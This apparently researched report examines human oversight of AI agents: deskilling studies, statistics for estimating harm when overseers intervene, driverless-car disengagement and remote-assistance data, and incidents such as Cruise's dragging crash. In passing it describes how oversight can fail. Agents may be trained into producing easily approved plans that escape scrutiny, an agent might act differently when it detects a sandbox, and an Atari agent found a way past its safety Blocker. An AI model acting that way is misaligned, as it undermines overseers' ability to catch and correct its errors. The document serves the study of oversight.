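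The last column of the table raises another doubt. Randomised trials find that AI raises detection by about 8 points. Yet doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas less often than they had without it earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the unassisted group had already lost skill. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

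A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal. Their measure was how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
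|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, so their decline may reflect a temporary habit that fades once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring about long-term skill, but less so for an overseer who uses an agent every day and has to take over without warning.

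The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate to about 23%. AI also didn't raise their detection rate while they used it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed.

### Programmers who never learned the task

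Doctors and pilots at least learned their work before automation arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people use AI on a task that is new to them. In this trial for Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

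The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error. One likely reason is that programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors they had to resolve during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one.

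How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, but the gap may last longer. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI and 26 without it took a test of what they remembered. The AI group scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the group without AI.

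Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents require less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They asked 54 computer science students to build a small browser game. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write the code themselves.

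Students who used the agent produced more accurate games in less time but understood their own code much less well, even though they could review each edit before accepting it. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, which amounts to a takeover, those who had used it did only slightly better, because they started with more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

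All of these experiments lasted hours or days, far less than a decades-long career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs in their practice records that AI was replacing their own effort. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of this improved more slowly, but the pattern did not hold among those who had reached elite competitions, where AI is banned. This is only a correlation, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

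### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that developers build agents around task completion and expect users to catch mistakes, yet give users a fast, dense stream of information and a series of approval requests. Users respond by approving without much thought. As they do less of the work, they lose the expertise they would need to judge it.

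They also describe how training could make this worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. The agent then produces more plans that are easy to approve, such as ones with confident summaries, and overseers examine them even less. This could happen without developers intending it, whenever they treat approval as a measure of good work.

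The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer it as a possibility and did not test it. Much of their evidence for skill loss concerns people who used AI to help with their own work, such as the Polish doctors. Nobody has yet followed overseers of AI agents for long enough to see whether the job makes them worse at it. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closest, but its participants failed to build an understanding rather than losing one they had.

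### Skills that may stop mattering

A critic could reply that some of these losses are harmless. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. Similarly, an overseer has little reason to stay in practice at writing scripts if the agent writes better ones. If the agent fails, the overseer could halt it and give the job to another agent.

This is a good argument against preserving every skill, and it applies most clearly to takeover. It is less convincing about noticing errors, because an overseer still has to recognise when an agent has done something nobody wanted, which even a more capable agent can do if its instructions are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that safety rules require human oversight now, whatever future agents may be able to do.

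But the reply also exposes a problem for redirection. Bainbridge observed that designers install a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the human has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and thought people could judge only whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. Such an overseer can still halt an agent when the results look unacceptable, but is poorly placed to tell it how to do the work differently.

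### Remedies and what they cost

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers have to stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and that system developers have spent decades looking for an affordable way to maintain the skills those tasks require.

**Scheduled manual work.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift. There is only weak evidence that a little practice is enough. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and Casner and colleagues thought this probably wasn't enough to keep their skills sharp. The Polish doctors' unassisted detection rate fell even though they did almost half their later colonoscopies without AI.

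Manual work also has to involve thought. In the Trio trial, people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it. Bainbridge noted that operators can write readings in a log without noticing what the readings are. The overseer of the copying job would probably learn more by writing a script for 100 records than by retyping the agent's script.

People can work more slowly or less well without AI. On one task in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students without AI took 11.4 minutes, while students with it took 5.9 minutes. In Poland, doctors found an adenoma in about three fewer patients per hundred on days without AI.

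A simulator lets people practise rare failures without risk. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed an expensive, realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Designers can't simulate faults they haven't thought of, so drills should teach general ways of investigating a problem.

The pilots' results support that advice. Seven of the 16 said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training repeated a few familiar failures. Drills should be cheaper for software agents than for aircraft, because a company can replay a real run on a copied database. Someone still has to keep inventing new faults, though.

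Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and treating a missed one as a sign that the overseer needs a break or retraining. This measures the ability to notice errors, which every form of oversight depends on. They did not test the idea, though, and a reliable measurement takes many errors. An overseer who catches 75% of errors has a 24% chance of catching all of the first five (0.75⁵) and a 6% chance of catching all of the first ten. People needed four and a half minutes to find an error in the original interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. At that rate, finding ten would take 45 minutes.

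The harness must also block any planted action that the overseer approves by mistake, or the test could delete real data. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which people with a computer aid made every decision themselves anyway, and checking the aid only added to their work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that employers could also use the results to judge staff.

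Rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, might prevent both fatigue and loss of skill. The Polish centres in effect tried the second kind, using AI on some days and not on others, but detection still fell. Perhaps doctors need longer periods without AI, but no study here compares different schedules. Rotation also takes time at each change of shift. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

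**Assistance that makes people think.** An agent could also explain its choices or ask the overseer to attempt part of the problem first. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI and then did worse without it than students who had never had it. A version of the AI designed as a tutor largely removed that harm. Students learning mathematics differ from professionals overseeing an agent, but at least a controlled experiment supports this remedy. Its main drawback may be that people don't want it. The students in the browser-game experiment knew they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred it because it was quick and easy to use.

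## What does each form of oversight reveal about an agent's safety?

An overseer who has lost the skill to notice errors intervenes less often, so an agent's record can improve even though the agent is no safer. Whether this matters depends on what a developer wants to show with the record. The developer might claim that the agent is safe alone, meaning that it rarely causes harm when nobody intervenes, or that it is safe with its overseer. A learner driver may be safe with an instructor who has a second brake pedal and still be dangerous alone.

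Each form of oversight obscures some of the evidence about how safely the agent would act on its own. If an overseer halts a run, nobody sees whether harm would have followed. If the overseer steers the agent instead, the run finishes, but the outcome depends partly on the human's guidance.

### A thousand runs without harm

Suppose an agent does 1,000 copying jobs. Overseers intervene in 40 of them, and no harm occurs. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, and the *rule of three* gives an upper limit for it. If every run has the same chance p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

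(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 runs the bound is 0.3%, or one harmful run in 333.

If the overseers steered the agent, all 1,000 runs finished, and the bound applies to the agent with its overseer. If they halted it, 40 jobs remain unfinished, and the same bound applies as long as someone has checked that the halts did no harm.

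The agent's own rate could be very different. If all 40 interventions were needless, it could be close to zero. If every one prevented harm, the agent alone would have caused harm in 4% of these runs, and allowing for chance, its true rate could be as high as 5.2%. Overseers halt the runs that look most dangerous, so the other 960 runs are not a fair sample, and it would be a mistake to apply the rule to them alone, which gives 0.31%.

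*Counterfactual replay* can narrow the range. The developer uses a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, to restore the state from just before each intervention, then lets the agent continue without help. If 10 of the 40 replays end in harm, the estimated rate of harm for the agent alone is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Replaying each case several times would be better, because a language model can produce different output from the same prompt.

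Medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common a side effect could still be when it never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no events" report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to agents. If a delivery program won't read the copied addresses until midnight, a check at noon will find no wrong deliveries.

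The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble those the agent will do later. If the 1,000 jobs came from only ten databases, and an agent that misreads a column in one database does so in every job from it, the test is closer to ten trials than to 1,000, and the exact bound for ten trials is 26%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers also apply the rule to subgroups of patients. If only 50 of the agent's runs involved deleting data, the bound for those runs is 6%.

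### Missed errors and needless interventions

So far the example assumes that nobody overlooked any harm. Suppose an audit of the 960 untouched runs finds five in which the agent corrupted records and no one noticed. The two rates are then

with the overseer: (M + C) / N

alone: (M + R) / N

N is the number of runs, M is the number of harms the overseer missed, R is the number of intervened runs that would have ended in harm without the intervention, and C is the number that ended in harm anyway. In the example, M is 5, R is 10 and C is 0.

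| What the developer counts | Agent with overseer | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every intervention as a prevented harm | 0% | 4% |
| Only harms in the replays | 0% | 1% |
| Harms in the replays and the audit | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Counting missed errors raises both rates and lets a developer calculate the overseer's detection rate, R / (R + M), which is 10 out of 15, or 67%. The list of interventions alone isn't enough, because it leaves out the errors the overseer missed.

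A small audit gives little reassurance. If the developer checks 100 of the 960 runs and finds no harm, the share of harmful runs could still be 3% by the rule of three, or about 29 of the 960.

Thirty of the 40 interventions were not needed to prevent harm, so counting interventions makes the agent look worse than it is. Under stop-only oversight, they also prevent up to 30 good jobs from finishing. Under steering-capable oversight, the jobs finish, but a needless correction can cause harm that the agent alone would not have caused, for example if the overseer names the wrong column. Such cases add to C and not to R, so an agent could be more dangerous with its overseer than without.

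### Replaying what a driver prevented

Developers of driverless cars have faced this problem for years, because they test cars with a trained person at the wheel. A *disengagement* is a switch out of automated driving, usually because that person takes over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo estimates what would have happened otherwise:

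1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor data from before the disengagement, and simulate where it would have driven.
2. They check whether that path overlaps the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If it does, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the simulation still shows contact, they estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

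The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian, but the person at the wheel sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to slow down. If a replay let the car keep slowing but left the recorded movement of the vehicle behind unchanged, it could show a collision even though the driver behind would have braked.

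The data cover 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and 2020, all in the Phoenix, Arizona, area. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. The rest led to 29 predicted contacts, in addition to the 18 that actually happened.

| Type of contact | Happened | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as one vehicle turning across another | 1 | 14 |
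| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The collisions that actually happened on the road were mainly other drivers running into these cars from behind. The simulations suggest that operators were preventing nearly all the angled collisions. Five of the eight most severe contacts, those in which an airbag would probably inflate, occurred only in simulation. The supervised record therefore understated how many contacts the cars would have had without operators and misrepresented which kinds the software was prone to.

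Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo built the models of human behaviour itself, and in this analysis each model produces a single response to a situation, although real drivers' responses vary. The driverless miles, with one collision, are too few to check the predictions.

Waymo replayed each case with the software that was running at the time, because the newest version already reflected lessons from those disengagements and its results could have been misleading. Likewise, a developer who has trained an agent on its 40 interventions can't use those cases to show that the new version is safe.

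Replay should be easy for a copying job, since the developer can restore the database and run the agent again. It is harder for an agent that emails customers, because someone has to simulate their replies, much as Waymo simulates other drivers. Waymo needs to predict only a few seconds after a disengagement, while an agent may have hours of work left, so the simulation has more time to diverge from what would really have happened. An agent might also behave differently if it detects that it is in a sandbox.

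### Why raw disengagement counts mislead

Without replay, people often judge driverless cars by how far they travel between disengagements, when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. From 2014, California required companies to report how often this happened each year. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the last period before the rules changed, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

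People have used disengagement figures to judge companies anyway. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticised the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro because its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the fall could also come from testing on harder roads or more cautious safety drivers. Companies also count disengagements differently, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls them "a messy statistic".

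Miles per disengagement can also rise without the cars becoming safer. A company could double the figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Interruption rates for coding agents have the same weakness.

California adopted rules in April 2026 that no longer require these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with serious failures. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a *system failure*, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. They must also report events such as hard braking, traffic violations and vehicles that get stuck.

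Hard braking is a useful addition because a sensor can record it whether or not the safety driver notices a problem. The narrower rule for takeovers is more debatable. If the software is working normally but misjudges a gap in traffic, the safety driver's intervention may not count as a response to a malfunction. An agent that copies addresses from the wrong column hasn't malfunctioned in that sense either, so a similar rule for agents could exclude some of the most important interventions.

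Another approach is to keep all disengagements and sort them by cause. *DRARL* (2025) describes software that generates 1,000 possible futures for each nearby road user and looks for very unlikely movements, such as a car suddenly pulling out to overtake. It correctly recognised 92.5% of video frames from casual disengagements and 94.7% of those from disengagements that the driving software had not caused. Those rates don't show how often it would dismiss a real failure as needless, which is the more dangerous mistake.

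### What interventions teach an agent

Interventions can also serve as training data. A veto marks an action as wrong, while a takeover also records what the human did instead.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of learning from vetoes, using Atari games. A person watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", which in Pong meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. When the person blocked an action, the software substituted a safe one and penalised the agent. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

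The agent mastered Pong without causing a catastrophe, but it kept attempting about one per hundred games and would have caused them without its Blocker. The tests suggest that it repeatedly forgot the penalty as it went on learning. The researchers could measure this tendency without replay because they had defined in advance which actions were catastrophic and could count each attempt. An overseer's halt is harder to interpret when nobody knows how the run would have continued.

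A system trained on human vetoes also learns from the mistaken ones. In the game Road Runner, the agent found that dying at the right moment let it replay an easy level for more points. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way that the Blocker did not catch. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

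They also calculated how long a person has to watch:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting the examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. As with Bainbridge's operators, a more reliable system produces fewer failures to learn from.

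A takeover gives the learner more information. In *HG-DAgger*, a method from Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), a driver takes the wheel when the car gets into danger, steers it to safety and then hands back control. After its initial training, the software learns only from what the human does during these takeovers. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the resulting software had no collisions and never left the road. Software trained with an earlier method, in which control switched at random between human and machine, collided once and left the road once, but the difference is too small to prove much.

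Kelly and colleagues also recorded how uncertain the software was each time the driver stepped in, and used this to set a danger threshold. In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. They warn that the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also learn from the moments when a person does nothing. They assume that someone is more likely to intervene when their own action would be much better than what they expect the robot to do:

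P(intervene) = Φ(Q_human − Q_robot − c)

Q is the value of each action, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If the human's action is better by 1 and intervening takes no effort, the probability that the human intervenes is 84%. If the effort is 2, it falls to 16%. The lack of an intervention is therefore good evidence that the robot is doing well only when intervening is easy.

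With this model, a robot arm learned to fit a block through a hole in a box with 80% success after four rounds of training, each with three attempts that a person could correct. The method assumes that the person can accurately predict what the robot will do. The evidence on automation surprises shows that overseers of AI agents often can't, so an agent could learn that an error was good work because its overseer didn't notice and correct it.

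The human's corrections may also be poor. Some methods allow for this by learning only from the decision to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a penalty and does not assume the human's actions were nearly optimal. This approach would suit an overseer who can still spot errors but is out of practice at fixing them.

*UniIntervene++* trains a second AI agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with a human as a backup. This could save a lot of human effort, but it makes the number of human interventions even less informative about the main agent's safety, because it can fall while that agent makes as many mistakes as before.

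### Language agents that ask too many questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) applies the idea to language agents. It studied small models that often asked needless questions about clear requests. For example, when a user asked the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, the agent would ask which draft, although there was only one. A simple program took the place of a human overseer, marking each needless question and supplying the right action. Human annotators who checked the program's verdicts agreed with almost all of them.

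The researchers used these labels to find activity inside each model that determined whether it asked or acted. In one model, they then changed that activity whenever the model was about to ask a question even though its internal state indicated that the request was clear. They tested the change on three sets of 200 tasks, with a simulated overseer that watched only some tasks and gave less attention to the kinds it trusted.

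| Test set | Interventions before | Interventions after | All failures before | All failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 9 | 91 | 24 |
| 2 | 65 | 0 | 86 | 17 |
| 3 | 72 | 2 | 95 | 16 |

In the second set, the agent failed 17 times, but the overseer never intervened. Interventions fell by 87% to 100%, while failures fell by 74% to 83%, so the intervention counts overstated the agent's improvement. The same could happen with a human overseer whose attention drifts as an agent improves.

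The correction also made the agent go ahead without asking more often when requests really were ambiguous, by two to four cases per hundred. Zavattari and colleagues also tried ordinary training on the overseer's corrections. It worked well on most of the other models, but on this one it removed too many useful questions in all three trials. An agent that learns from interventions can therefore stop making one mistake and start making another, and the developer needs new runs to check whether this has happened.

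### What a safety case has to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. California's new rules require one for driverless cars, covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service. They therefore have to move from evidence about the car with its overseer to evidence about the car alone.

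Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a contact would show only that the rate is below about 60 contacts per million miles. That limit is roughly eight times the rate in Waymo's data, counting the simulated contacts, so these test miles cannot support a safety case by themselves.

A developer who relies on an overseer needs evidence about the overseer as well as the agent, and steering requires more of it:

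| Evidence | Stop-only oversight | Steering-capable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of harmful errors the overseer notices | The same, and how often the overseer identifies the cause |
| Response time | Time to a complete halt, compared with the time to harm | Time until a correction or takeover is effective, or until a pause if the agent can wait |
| Reliability of the control | The halt reaches sub-agents and background processes and leaves a safe state | The same for any halt or pause, and the agent follows corrections without damaging finished work |
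| Competence of the human | Knows when to stop the agent and when stopping is dangerous | Can also choose the right correction or do the work |

A simple calculation shows how these combine. Suppose the agent alone causes harm in 1.5% of runs. The overseer notices 80% of harmful errors, acts in time in 90% of those cases, and has a stop that works 99% of the time. The remaining rate of harm is

1.5% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.43%

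If the overseer redirects the agent instead and 90% of corrections succeed, the rate is about 0.54%, assuming every failed correction causes harm. A perfect stop would reduce the stop-only rate to 0.42%, while raising detection to 90% would reduce it to 0.30%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores harm from needless interventions. In practice, the errors that are hardest to notice may also leave the least time to act, which would make the true rates higher.

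The stop is the easiest part to test. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which software could run overnight. To show that an overseer detects at least 95% of errors, the developer has to plant about 60, and the overseer has to catch them all. At the pace of the experiment on agent traces, each overseer would need four and a half hours of concentrated work, and the developer would need more trials after a single miss. Testing corrections takes even longer because each kind of task needs its own tests.

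These tests should use the people who will oversee the agent, working under the same conditions as on the job. In the Atari experiment, two of the researchers did the blocking, and they knew exactly which catastrophes to look for. California's rules require a test driver to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and to be ready to take over immediately. An agent's overseer, by contrast, may have other work to do. A detection rate measured in a quiet hour with one agent does not apply to someone supervising ten.

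The California DMV expects companies to keep refining a safety case throughout the life of the driving system. An agent needs new tests with each new model version, covering how it behaves on its own and how it responds to corrections. The human overseers need new tests when new staff join or after a year with little to correct, even if the agent has not changed.

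## What do driverless car fleets show about stopping, advising and remote driving?

Once a company removes the test driver from its cars, staff have to help over a network or in person. Robotaxis therefore show how people stop, redirect and take over machines from a distance when a small staff serves thousands of vehicles.

### Stopping, asking and being driven

A driverless car that can't continue can bring itself to a *minimal-risk condition*, a stable stop like the one UN Regulation 157 requires when a driver doesn't respond. This is the car's version of a safe state, and the car can reach it without a human or a connection. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request for help went unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

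In *remote assistance*, a person answers a question or proposes a path, but the software still does the driving. Motional describes the usual sequence in its letter to Markey. The car stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. A remote agent (here, a human employee) approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car carries out the manoeuvre only if its sensors show that it is safe. Approving the plan is management by consent, and suggesting another path is a kind of redirection, except that the software can reject the suggestion.

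In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over the network, which is a takeover. The driver sees the road late and the commands arrive late, so even with instant reactions the car travels a distance

d = v × (t_up + t_down)

before a command takes effect. Here v is the car's speed, t_up is the delay from car to human and t_down is the delay back. Motional reports delays of 300 and 80 milliseconds. It doesn't drive its cars remotely, but with those delays a car would travel 11 metres at 65 mph, 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 34 centimetres at 2 mph.

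*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance. Network delay probably matters less there. Waymo says its cars wait "a matter of seconds" on average for advice, and most of that must be the time a person needs to read and respond. The advice can still be out of date when it arrives, so the car has to check the road again before moving.

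The companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's staff show who uses which method:

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve plans or suggest paths | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
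| Tesla | Advise, change the path, send short commands, drive as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the only company that says its staff may drive cars remotely, and it did not disclose its connection delay. It limits the risk by letting staff take control only at 2 mph or less, capping the car's speed at 10 mph while they drive, and having the software check the connection before accepting commands. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

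Waymo is also the only company whose figures allow an estimate of how many vehicles each person serves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so each agent on duty covers roughly 340 miles of driving an hour. These people wait in a pool, answer one request and return to it, rather than watching particular cars.

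All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often humans help. Waymo argues that the number of requests would not be informative, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. It could avoid that problem by publishing only the number that people answered. Motional does report that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%. That suggests the software has learned to handle them, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

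### A car that stopped and then moved

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision, and the car began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

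Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Together, these errors led the car to move on instead of making an emergency stop.

After a minor collision, pulling over is often sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Cruise's software chose between stopping in place and pulling over based on a mistaken reading of the scene. In the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that its cars might try to leave the road after a collision when they should stay where they were. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, and Cruise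 corrected the fault with a software update. An AI agent that automatically cleans up after a halt carries a similar risk. It may delete files it takes to be temporary and destroy the only good copy of the records.

A human can help by deciding when a stopped car should move again. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had already walked away with minor injuries, so this was an easier case than Cruise's. Waymo's letter also says its cars will pull over after a collision with or without human confirmation, so if nobody responds, the software must judge whether moving is safe.

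Stopping the whole fleet took longer. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise later recounted that one of the regulator's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless operations everywhere two days after the suspension.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

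Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities commission, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) supply the timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals fail. Waymo reports no notable problems for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
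| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and some cars wait at dark junctions. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stalled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars. |
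| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for a human. Stops that ended with the car driving on by itself may still have caused harm, for example by delaying a bus or an ambulance.

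Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Suppose 70 human agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day, 100 requests arrive each minute. If a power cut adds 60 more, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait more than two minutes. Average demand hides this danger because a blackout can make many cars running the same software need help at once. Waiting cars also create congestion, which may produce more requests.

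Waiting cars can block each other too. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard when remote assistance treats each car separately.

The surge also slowed the people trying to get cars out of the way. Firefighters who meet a stalled car first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external audio system. If staff can't move the car remotely, the company may release control so a firefighter can drive it. That evening, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city's emergency line was also receiving about 40% more calls than usual. A disaster can therefore increase the demand for human help while leaving the people affected less time to wait for it.

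Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and can mark a region as having lost power so that its cars ask for help less often. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but this also removes some human checks in unusual conditions. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends partly on how good the human answers were.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

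Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. By December 2025, state officials had reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month to update their software.

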